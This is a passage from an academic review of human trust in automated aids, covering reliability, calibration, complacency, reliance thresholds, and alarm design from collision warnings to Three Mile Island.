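Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001), in *Automated Diagnostic Aids*, varied an aid's reliability and measured what people thought of it. Participants diagnosed pump failures in a simulated waste-processing plant, with an aid that was right 100, 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Halfway through, the accuracy of the best and worst aids changed to 80 per cent, so all three groups ended with equally reliable aids.

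Participants were sensitive to both the aid's initial reliability and later changes in it. However, how often they agreed with the aid did not match their estimates of its reliability or their stated confidence. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should assess trust by asking people and reliance by observing what they do. The experiment shows that actual reliability affects estimates, confidence and behaviour, but it does not show that the estimates affect confidence or behaviour.

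Oduor's doctoral research at North Carolina State University, *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality* (2006), looked more directly at the link between perceived reliability and trust. Participants managed a simulated city, adding hospitals, housing and businesses to keep its people healthy, while a decision aid with high or low reliability made suggestions. Some participants also saw the aid's algorithm, as text or as a diagram. Oduor reports that perceived reliability directly influenced trust, and that showing the algorithm in either format also affected trust.

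This design can't support the word "directly", because the experiment varied the aid's reliability and not people's estimates of it. The two measures also overlap, since perceived reliability is one of the five parts of the trust questionnaire that Oduor used, alongside technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Even if the five parts of a score were uncorrelated and varied equally, each would correlate with the total at about 0.45 because the total includes it.

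The effect of showing the algorithm doesn't have this problem, because Oduor varied the explanation separately from the aid's reliability. A difference in trust between people with and without the explanation therefore cannot come from the aid's error rate. It is less clear whether the explanation changed their estimates of the aid's reliability or gave them a separate reason to trust it.

### Different trust in the same railway system

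The 21 signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed all had at least five years' experience with the same type of automation, the automatic route-setting system (ARS), but still disagreed about it. Their trust was neutral on average, though three strongly disagreed with the statement "I trust ARS". The signallers agreed that ARS performs well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it does so during disruption, a difference that a single trust score would not show.

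An observer recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. Balfe and colleagues then compared signallers who had worked at the same desk at the same time of day, when the timetable was the same. They grouped the signallers by the share of time each spent intervening, which ranged from 1 to 19 per cent across all the observations. Those who intervened least reported more trust and were more likely to say they understood how the system works and why it makes its decisions. The two groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence.

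Actual reliability is unlikely to explain these differences, because colleagues at the same desk had much the same automation and traffic. It is unclear whether understanding the system leads signallers to leave it alone, or whether signallers who leave it alone learn more about what it does. The groups were also small, with eight low interveners and five high ones. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements for each of three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would reach the usual level of significance by chance. They found nine significant differences, so the overall pattern is stronger evidence than any one result.

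### A null result, and the size of the effect

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) expected reliability to have a large effect on trust but found almost none. They had 22 US Army drone operators search for a target in a flight simulator for an hour. An automated system reported enemy vehicles, and the operators had to check whether the vehicles were there. The reports were correct 90 per cent of the time for half the operators and 70 per cent for the rest.

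Average scores on two trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. For one questionnaire, Wilson and colleagues report a t value of 3.0 and a p value of 0.77, which cannot both be right. A t value of 0.30 would fit the p value and the very small effect they describe.

Operators with the better system agreed more strongly with two of the questionnaire's 25 statements: that the system analysed problems consistently, and that they believed it over themselves when they were uncertain. The first suggests that they had noticed some difference in performance. But the overall score showed no difference, and about one of the 25 statements would be expected to show a difference at the 5 per cent level by chance.

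Fatigue may have mattered too. The operators took part after working at least 12 hours, and the gap in trust between the two systems was widest among the most tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people pay more attention to a system's accuracy when deciding whether to trust it. That is possible, but the analysis divided 22 people into six groups, with fewer than four people per group on average.

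*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of many studies and found an average experimental effect on trust of 0.71 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person picked at random from the higher-trust condition would report more trust than a person picked from the other condition about 69 times in 100. An experiment with 11 people in each group would detect this effect only about a third of the time. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 participants and an even larger effect, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. Their null result shows that a gap in reliability does not always produce a measurable gap in trust, but it is not good evidence that reliability has no effect.

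The figure of 0.71 covers all the factors that researchers varied in experiments, not just reliability. In studies that measured factors without varying them, Hancock and colleagues found an average correlation with trust of 0.26, equivalent to about 7 per cent of the variation in trust. The robot's performance, including its reliability, was among the strongest influences, and the person's characteristics had little effect.

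*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan et al., 2023) reviewed 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. People may therefore differ more in how much they trust the same system. Neither meta-analysis separates actual from perceived reliability, because an experiment that changes a machine's error rate usually changes both.

### Which belief predicts trust best

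Perceived reliability is one of several beliefs that might underlie trust. Muir and Moray distinguished predictability (whether the machine behaves consistently), dependability (whether the operator can count on it) and faith (whether it will cope with situations it has not yet met). They expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith, the order proposed in a theory of close relationships between people. They found the reverse, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start and predictability the best at the end.

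Jieun Lee disputes this order. In the first of the two repeat experiments, dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four points tested, from the first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. In the second, it was the best predictor at every point except the end of training, when faith was. Lee suggests that people who have grown up with automation start with different expectations than students in the 1980s did. The Japanese students in the first repeat left the pump on automatic 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment. This fits a generational change, but the experiments also differed in country, default pump settings and the participants' training.

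The wording of the questions may explain part of the result. Lee measured dependability by asking how far people could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. Many people would see little difference between the two questions. In the first repeat, dependability ratings accounted for 86 to 92 per cent of the variation in trust, about what one would expect from asking nearly the same question twice. Ratings of the three beliefs were also closely related to one another, and each analysis used only nine or ten people, so a few different answers can change which belief best predicts trust.

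### Whether trust explains anything

If questions about trust and dependability are almost interchangeable, a sceptic may ask what trust adds. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader version of this objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, where they argued that researchers have mistaken everyday labels such as complacency and situation awareness for explanations. Such a label replaces one vague description with another, and it can fit any outcome, so no evidence can count against it. Critics have applied the same argument to trust. For example, saying that a crew failed to check the autopilot because they trusted it too much is circular if the only evidence of too much trust is that they failed to check.

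Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* that researchers can define trust by specific measures, distinguish it from performance, and use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong. On this view, using trust to explain behaviour is not circular when researchers measure trust independently of that behaviour.

The pasteurisation experiments provide mixed evidence that trust predicts use of automation. In Jieun Lee's first experiment, people who trusted the pump more left it on automatic for longer, with a correlation of 0.31. In the second, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Taking self-confidence into account may improve the prediction. In the second experiment, people used the automatic pump 26 per cent of the time when their confidence in running the pump themselves exceeded their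 trust in it, and 36 per cent when trust was higher. The difference is in the direction expected if operators compare the machine with themselves, although Lee warns that it may reflect differences between individuals. The railway study also provides some support for a link between trust and behaviour, because the observer recorded signallers' behaviour before they answered the questions about trust.

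The objection is strongest against studies that define "trust" loosely. Researchers have measured it with a single slider, a 12-item checklist, and a five-part questionnaire, and by how often people use a system. Two studies' results on trust can therefore differ because they measured different things. The reply shows that the concept can be testable, but each study still has to distinguish trust from both perceived reliability and reliance.

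### Causal claims that the designs permit

Experiments that randomly assign people to more or less reliable systems can show that actual reliability affects trust. They measure only the overall effect of the machine's errors on the operator's answer, so they do not identify the steps in between.

Experiments that change what people see or know about a system without changing its performance can show that actual reliability is not enough to predict trust. Examples include Jieun Lee's use of misleading displays, Oduor's use of explanations, and the experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach described earlier, in which a model's stated accuracy affected trust. Stated accuracy is the most relevant of these because it bears directly on people's estimate of reliability, whereas an explanation of an algorithm may raise or lower trust without changing that estimate.

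A mediation analysis cannot show that perceived reliability affects trust unless researchers have good reason to think that nothing else links the two. A stronger test would give two groups the same aid with the same record, but tell one group that the aid had been 95 per cent accurate in the past and the other that it had been 85 per cent accurate. The researchers would then measure perceived reliability and trust with questions that do not overlap. If the stated accuracy changed both, perceived reliability would be a plausible cause of the change in trust.

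To test whether errors affect trust other than by lowering perceived reliability, researchers would need to give two groups of operators aids with different error rates, along with information that leads both groups to estimate the same reliability. If the group with the more error-prone aid still trusted it less, something besides their estimates would have to be affecting trust, such as the shock of one conspicuous mistake.

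## What happens when trust does not match reliability

Misplaced trust does harm when it leads an operator to a worse choice. The simplest case is an operator who must either follow an aid on every item or ignore it completely. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time alone does better to follow an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time and to ignore one that is right 70 per cent of the time. This applies Dzindolet and colleagues' rational-choice standard for misuse and disuse, assuming that only accuracy matters.

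The operator, however, has to choose based on perceived reliability. In every row of the table, the operator is right 80 per cent of the time when working alone and misjudges the aid's reliability by 15 percentage points.

| Aid's actual reliability | Perceived reliability | Choice | Resulting accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | Work alone | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 85% | Use the aid | 70% | 10 points |
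| 97% | 82% | Use the aid | 97% | None |
| 60% | 75% | Work alone | 80% | None |

Misjudging an aid's reliability reduces accuracy only if the operator's own accuracy lies between the aid's actual and perceived reliability. The loss is then the difference between the aid's accuracy and the operator's, regardless of the size of the misjudgement. An operator who is 80 per cent accurate and rates an 81 per cent aid at 79 per cent will reject the aid and lose one percentage point of accuracy. If the same operator rates the 97 per cent aid at 82 per cent, the 15-point error has no effect on accuracy because the operator still uses the aid.

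### What the model leaves out

The model gives all errors equal weight. Suppose that in 100 echoes the 90 per cent aid misses 8 boats and mistakes clutter for a boat twice, while the operator misses 2 boats and mistakes clutter for a boat 18 times. If a wasted launch counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed boat as 10, the aid's errors add up to 82 units and the operator's to 38, although the operator makes twice as many errors.

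It also ignores workload. An operator who also has to answer a radio may reasonably accept an aid that is slightly worse than his own best effort. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), participants searched images for threats with an aid's help while also doing a manual tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy in the search to give more attention to the tracking.

Finally, the operator can use both judgements instead of choosing between them. Suppose he labels each echo before seeing the answer of the 70 per cent aid, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62 echoes in 100, of which 56 are right, and disagree on 38. If he looks again at those 38 and labels 90 per cent of them correctly, his total rises from 80 to about 90. Under the model he should reject this aid, yet it adds about ten points by showing him which echoes to check again. The gain shrinks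 if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, cause errors in both, because they will then agree on more wrong answers.

### Confidence in oneself

Operators can also misjudge their own reliability. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time and an operator working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. If he knows the aid's accuracy but believes his own is 92 per cent, he will work alone and lose ten percentage points of accuracy, just as he would if he rejected the aid because he underrated it. If he underrates both, putting the aid at 75 per cent and himself at 70, the two errors cancel out and he will still use the aid.

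In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had participants rate their trust in the automatic controllers of a simulated pasteurisation plant and their confidence in running the plant by hand. Participants generally used the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control when it didn't. A time-series model accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of three controllers. The model also allowed for each person's bias towards manual or automatic control, so the difference between trust and self-confidence explains less of the variation than those figures suggest.

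This rule did not hold in Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000), which studied automation that took on more of the decision. In that experiment, trust depended on how the system behaved, including its false diagnoses, while self-confidence depended on the operator's own traits and experiences. If the machine's record does not affect self-confidence, an overconfident operator could watch an aid perform well for weeks and still prefer to work by hand.

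Self-confidence may also limit what people gain from a good aid. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), participants compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Those whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence tended to achieve more of the possible improvement, with a rank correlation of 0.32. But even the participants who trusted the system scored below the 95 per cent they could have reached by copying every answer. The correlation is modest, and it does not show that more trust would have helped the others, because the researchers measured trust and self-confidence but did not manipulate them.

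Lee and Moray concluded that designers should help operators judge both their own ability and the machine's. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) pursues a similar aim for AI advice, with strategies for identifying, before the task starts, people whose self-confidence is well calibrated.

### Reliable automation gets less checking

Operators who choose to use an automated system still have to decide how closely to watch it. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed at one level, high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

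After about 20 minutes, participants using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting malfunctions that the automation missed than those using automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected these malfunctions very well in both conditions. The experiment found a difference between constant and changing reliability, although researchers often cite it as evidence that high reliability makes people complacent. It suggests that people stop checking a system that has behaved the same way for a while if they also have other tasks.

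Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar problem among experienced air traffic controllers using an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid improved their performance and lowered their workload when it worked reliably. But when it failed to warn of one conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Eye-movement recordings showed that controllers who missed it had looked less at the radar display when they had the aid. These recordings are stronger evidence of reduced monitoring than the miss alone, because a controller can look at two aircraft and still misjudge their paths.

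Schuler pooled experiments in which operators could check an aid's output against other information. The better the aid performed, the less often they checked. The decline seemed steeper for checks made while the aid was silent than for checks on its alarms, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

In an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2021, participants told to expect low reliability were better at detecting a failure. The drawback of such a warning is that operators then spend more time checking correct outputs.

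Reduced checking can cancel the safety benefit of a more reliable aid. If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator catches 8 in 10 of its errors, 2 per cent of the labels end up wrong. If the manufacturer improves the aid to 98 per cent and the operator stops checking, the operator does much less work, but 2 per cent of the labels still end up wrong.

The operator was not necessarily wrong to stop checking. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor cannot watch everything at once. Researchers would have to show that the operator checked less often than an optimal strategy requires. For example, if a check takes one minute and an undetected error wastes 50 minutes of work, checking saves time only when the aid is wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. The operator should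 then check every label if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but none if it is right 99 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes that the aid's reliability stays at 99 per cent. An operator who never checks will not find out if it falls to 90 per cent, so some checking is worthwhile for the information alone. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how quickly the system could deteriorate and what else would reveal the deterioration.

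### When an aid is worse than none

In the decision model, an aid need not make operators worse off, because they can ignore it. In practice, however, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better without its advice.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tried to find how reliable an aid must be to help rather than harm performance. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. A comparison scored 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if neither. A few comparisons from studies that had tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. A straight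 line fitted to the scores against reliability crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

This figure has become a common rule of thumb, but the scoring behind it is crude. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so a large benefit in a small experiment could score 0 and a trivial one in a large experiment could score 1.

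Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency wanted to know whether a conflict probe, which predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead, was accurate enough to show on the main radar display. The researchers kept nine of the 16 studies, added three and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. The studies they dropped included the 1993 complacency experiment, which had no adequate condition without automation.

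Their fitted line was d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64, where d is the benefit of the aid in standard deviations. It predicts that an aid with 80 per cent reliability improves performance by about 1.05 standard deviations and one with 60 per cent reliability worsens it by about 0.37. The line crosses zero at 65 per cent reliability, close to the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval for the crossing point is 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in the effects, and this fell to 13 per cent without two influential comparisons that had unusually large benefits.

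The line fits poorly because aids of similar reliability had very different effects. An aid that was right 67 per cent of the time improved performance in a visual search task by about three standard deviations, while some comparisons with a 60 per cent aid in a simulated flight showed a loss of more than two. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, in similar tasks, and Rein and colleagues say that the other ten studies would not give a crossover point. In both studies, participants did the aided task alongside more important work, so the evidence that poor aids do harm comes from people who had less time to check the advice.

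There is also reason to doubt that one percentage could apply to every task, because the break-even point in the decision model is the operator's own accuracy. That is 80 per cent for the operator described above, but it might be 55 per cent for the same person reading a cluttered screen in a storm. The break-even point is lower still for an operator who uses the aid only as a second opinion.

The percentage also depends on what counts as a correct answer. The conflict probe scored well above the crossover point when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for all the aircraft pairs in the test set that it had correctly left unflagged. When they gave it no credit for these pairs, it fell below 39 per cent, the lower end of the interval. A high score may mean little when the events an aid is meant to detect are rare. One aid in their data was right 95 per cent of the time but detected only 40 per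 cent of these events.

Other studies that point to a 70 per cent threshold measured trust, not whether the automation improved performance. Yu et al. (2019) found that people's trust rose as they used systems that were more than 70 per cent accurate and fell as they used less accurate ones. Rittenberg and colleagues' advice that automation should start at about 70 per cent reliability is also based on trust ratings. An aid at that level could gain people's trust and still make a skilled operator less accurate.

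### Whether better calibration improves performance

Much of the interest in calibration rests on the assumption that it improves people's performance. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) gives the usual reasoning that if a person's trust is well calibrated and the aid is more accurate than the person, the two together should achieve better accuracy. It also warns that trust may not predict whether people detect the automation's failures.

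*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested the assumption that well-calibrated users perform better. Students screened X-ray images with an automated aid, and their calibration was measured in three ways: how accurately they perceived the aid's reliability at one time, how closely their estimates followed changes in its reliability, and how closely their trust followed those changes. Only the first measure was significantly related to performance and to detecting the aid's failures. Together, the three measures explained 9 per cent of the variation in performance and 4 per cent of the variation in failure detection.

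One explanation comes from the decision model. Suppose four operators, each right 80 per cent of the time alone, rate a 90 per cent aid at 81, 85, 95 and 99 per cent. Their estimates are off by 5 to 9 points, but all four use the aid because they rate it above themselves, and none loses any accuracy. A fifth operator, equally accurate alone, rates the aid at 79 per cent, an error of 11 points, and loses ten points of accuracy by not using it. In a group like this, calibration and performance would be only loosely related, although correcting the fifth operator's estimate would be well worth doing. Operators also cannot tell from an accurate overall estimate which cases to check, as with the harbour aid in rain.

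People can also adapt to a system without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) used a colour task like Rittenberg and colleagues', with an aid that improved for one group and deteriorated for the other. Trust did not differ between the groups, but people depended on the aid more when it was more reliable. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback, and their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability while their trust did not. Performance is weaker evidence of adaptation than dependence is, because even someone who keeps accepting half of an aid's advice will score higher when the aid improves.

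These experiments are a reason not to try to correct trust ratings themselves, but less of a reason to neglect perceived reliability. How accurately people perceived reliability was the only measure that mattered in Merritt and colleagues' study.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object more broadly that researchers misapply calibration to "large-world" decisions, in which some of the options, possible outcomes or goals are unknown or unknowable. They argue that it suits "small-world" decisions, in which all of these are known. In their example, a hiker caught in fog asks an AI tool which path to take, and the tool recommends the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is injured. The tool was right about distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

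Benk and Sokol say that calibrating trust requires a fixed question, a fixed standard and a way to tell whether the output was correct. Large-world decisions may lack all three. Advice can even change what a person wants, which changes the standard for judging that advice. Benk and Sokol want AI tools to help people work out their goals and choose how to decide, with delegating to the tool as only one option.

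One reply is that calibration needs a better formal definition. Guo and colleagues (2024) provide one based on statistical decision theory, which compares people's reliance with that of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition works only after someone has specified the decision. Hullman and colleagues (2025) agree that experiments often leave the decision underspecified, but they see this as a flaw in the experiments. They argue that without a defined payoff, researchers can describe what people do but cannot rigorously determine what they should have done.

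The hiker's case is also less of a problem for calibration than it first appears, because Lee and See's account of trust includes the system's purpose. A hiker who trusts a distance calculator to choose a safe route has misjudged that purpose. Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee a good result every time, either. Benk and Sokol themselves accept calibration for well-defined problems, and much of the work in this field is on such problems. For example, there is a right answer to whether a radar echo is a boat, even if the harbour office learns it late. But the decision to close the harbour before a storm depends on how much the office is prepared to risk, so an accurate estimate of the aid's reliability is only part of what the office needs to decide.

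## What warning lights and horns do well and where they fail

Operators who no longer watch a system closely need something else to alert them to its failures. On most equipment, this is a threshold alarm, a light or horn that turns on when a measured quantity passes a limit. It can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, and it works whatever caused the quantity to pass the limit, including causes that no designer foresaw. However, it does not tell the operator what the cause is. An engine temperature alarm sounds the same for a leaking hose, a broken pump and a fire.

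### From a measurement to a single signal

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, used a collision alarm that compares the gap to the car ahead with a warning distance, D:

D = V₁R + V₁²/(2a₁) − V₂²/(2a₂)

- V₁ is the speed of the driver's own car, and V₂ is the speed of the car ahead.
- R is the driver's assumed reaction time, 1 second.
- a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which the two cars are assumed to brake, both 5.88 metres per second squared.

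The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, the second is the distance it then needs to stop, and the third is the distance the car ahead needs to stop. The alarm sounds when the gap is shorter than D. If both cars are doing 80 kilometres an hour, the last two terms cancel and D is about 22 metres. If the car ahead has slowed to 60, D rises to about 41 metres.

The system therefore works with a distance and two speeds, but the driver hears only one sound. At those last speeds, a gap of 40 metres and a gap of 15 metres set off the same alarm, although the second is far more urgent. The driver also can't tell from the sound what the formula assumes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs another 11 metres, and on a wet road the warning may come too late however quickly the driver reacts.

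Designers can make such an alarm sound earlier or later, but this usually trades one kind of error for another. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System on Trust and Reliance Behavior* describes an experiment that isolates this trade-off. Participants decided whether a mine was present, helped by an aid with two settings. In both settings, the aid was right on 83 per cent of trials and equally able to distinguish a mine's presence from its absence. The settings differed only in how readily the aid reported a mine.

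| | Cautious setting | Ready setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 trials without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 trials with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 87% | 79% |
| Share of silences that are true | 80% | 88% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. An operator who knows only that the aid is 83 per cent reliable cannot tell whether to be more suspicious of its alarms or of its silences.

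### Why most alarms for rare faults are false

Half of the trials in that experiment contained a mine. Real faults are usually much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also sounds falsely in 1 per cent of fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours, the expected results are:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
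|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Alarm is silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of faults and also in 1 per cent of fault-free hours. Over 100,000 hours, 100 of which contain a fault, it gives 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are true. False alarms are about ten times as common as true ones because there are so many more fault-free hours than faults.

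Catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. Silence is almost always correct, since only one of the 98,902 silent hours contains a fault. An operator can therefore have good reason to doubt this device when it sounds and trust it when it is silent. Its overall accuracy of 99 per cent doesn't show this difference, and a device that never sounded would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

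Alarms can be worth checking even when most of them are false. Operators have to check about 11 alarms to find one fault, which is worthwhile if missing a fault is worse than making 11 checks. But an operator may conclude otherwise from experience, because there is a 39 per cent chance that their first ten alarms will all be false.

The same alarm can also be more likely to be true at some times than at others. If the fault occurs in 1 hour out of 50 during storms, and the alarm's miss and false-alarm rates stay the same, about 67 per cent of alarms during storms are true. The horn sounds the same in all conditions, so the operator has to learn about the weather from another source.

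Rates on the road have been less extreme than 9 per cent. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on. Per 100 miles, the system gave about one warning and 0.45 false alarms, so a little under half of the warnings were false.

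### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alarm and its silence can differ greatly in reliability, so researchers measure compliance (responding to an alarm) separately from reliance on silence. In the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In another simple account, every error lowers the operator's trust in the device and so reduces both.

Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, found a pattern that neither account fully predicts. Sixty younger and 60 older adults drove a simulated combine harvester, steering by hand while an imperfect automated system watched for obstacles. When most of the system's errors were false alarms, participants depended on it too little when it sounded and too much when it was silent. When most were misses, the reverse happened. Errors in one state therefore made people more willing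 to depend on the system in the other, which a single level of trust that falls with every error cannot explain.

Judging by the mine-detection figures, the pattern is partly sensible. When total accuracy is fixed, an aid that gives more false alarms also misses less, so people have more reason to trust it when it is silent. But the participants in the harvester reacted more strongly in both directions than the system's record justified.

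Older adults in the harvester study adapted in the same way as younger ones but took longer. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found similar average trust ratings in the two age groups, but younger adults lowered theirs more after the automation failed. The researchers suggest that older adults may be more complacent about automation. Slower learning could produce the same difference, and trust ratings alone cannot separate the two explanations.

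Abe and colleagues challenge a different assumption, that false alarms damage trust most because people stop believing the warnings. In their first experiment, eight employees of a Japanese car research institute made 15 short drives in a simulator. The car ahead braked sharply once in each drive. The system gave false alarms in drives 7 to 9, and drivers became slower to brake after a warning. Neither their reaction times nor their trust returned to the earlier level in the last six drives, although the system worked properly in all of them.

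In the second experiment, nine other employees received no alarm in drives 7 to 9 when the car ahead braked. They braked later than they did in subsequent tests without any warning system. A driver with a warning system may rely on its silence and wait for the alarm, instead of watching the road as they would without one. Those who had trusted the system most tended to have the longest delays, with one exception.

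Trust fell further after the missing alarms than after the false ones. This may be because a false alarm led at worst to needless braking, while a missing alarm left the driver closing on a car that was stopping. Each drive also had only one event that called for a warning, so a system that missed it had failed completely on that drive. In the search experiment by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, described earlier, both kinds of error had similar effects. Which kind hurts trust more probably depends on its consequences and on how easily people notice it.

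The evidence for this comparison is weak. It compares two small groups, and the analyses within each experiment treat every drive as a separate observation, although each person contributed 15 drives. The test statistic for the comparison between error types is identical to the one reported earlier for trust in the first experiment, which suggests a copying mistake.

### False alarms that drivers can understand

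Lees and Lee argue that drivers see differences between false alarms that a count of false alarms and misses leaves out. They classify alarms by the three bases of trust described earlier (purpose, process and performance), which gives eight types.

| Type of alarm | Did the designer intend it? | Can the driver see why it sounded? | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
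| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nuisance | No | Yes | No |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes |
| False | No | No | No |

The usual two-way classification of alarms treats an unnecessary alarm and a false one as the same error. Lees and Lee tested whether they have the same effect. They had 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drive on a simulated urban road for about 27 minutes, and each driver met the same 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car straightening up or a wide vehicle drifting briefly into the lane. Four were similar but turned dangerous, forcing the driver to brake or steer. In the last, a parked car suddenly pulled out.

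Sixteen drivers had no warning system. Another 16 had an accurate one, which sounded only for the five dangerous events. The third group's system also gave unnecessary alarms for the 12 harmless events. The fourth group's system gave its 12 extra alarms 100 metres before or after the harmless events, so they seemed to have no cause. The last two systems had the same measured reliability, with 5 useful alarms in 17, or 29 per cent. Half the drivers in each group also had to search for phrases on a touch screen as they drove.

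Two of the systems were each right 29 per cent of the time. On a scale of 1 to 5, trust averaged 2.5 in the one with unexplained false alarms and 3.8 in the one with unnecessary alarms. Trust in the system that was always right averaged 3.3, which was not significantly different from 3.8.

Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Drivers braked after 82 per cent of unnecessary alarms and 35 per cent of false ones. Much of that gap comes from the events themselves, since people brake when a car drifts into the lane, with or without an alarm. But drivers who heard an alarm at the harmless events braked more often than the three groups who got no alarm at those events. In the four dangerous events that followed the same patterns, drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those used to false alarms slowed down less than drivers with either of the other systems and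 had to swerve more often.

Lees and Lee attribute the difference to whether drivers can understand why an alarm sounded. A driver who hears an alarm as a truck edges over the line learns what the system reacts to, even if the alarm was unnecessary, but learns nothing from a random false alarm. Lees and Lee recommend that designers work harder to remove false alarms than unnecessary ones.

Another possible explanation is that drivers counted the unnecessary alarms as correct, because each pointed to a real vehicle doing something slightly risky. Perceived reliability would then have differed between the two systems even though the experimenters' count was the same, and understanding need not have affected trust separately. The researchers did not ask drivers to estimate reliability, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Both give reason to doubt that a designer's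 count of errors matches the operator's.

The experiment also could not directly measure how much drivers relied on the system's silence, because the system never missed a danger. The false alarms were not fully random, because each came near an event. Lees and Lee warn that their sample was big enough to detect only large effects. Neither the warning system nor the distraction made a significant difference when the parked car pulled out at the end. Drivers also received 12 extra alarms in half an hour, far more than on real roads, and the study did not follow them long enough to show whether understandable alarms become merely annoying.

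### Alarm floods

A car may have one collision alarm, but a refinery or power station measures thousands of quantities, many with their own alarms. These quantities affect one another, so a single failure can push dozens of them past their limits in quick succession, which engineers call an alarm flood.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators could not suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. None of the alarms identified the valve, and one operator later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. An indicator light went out when the control system commanded the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean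 that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for over two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

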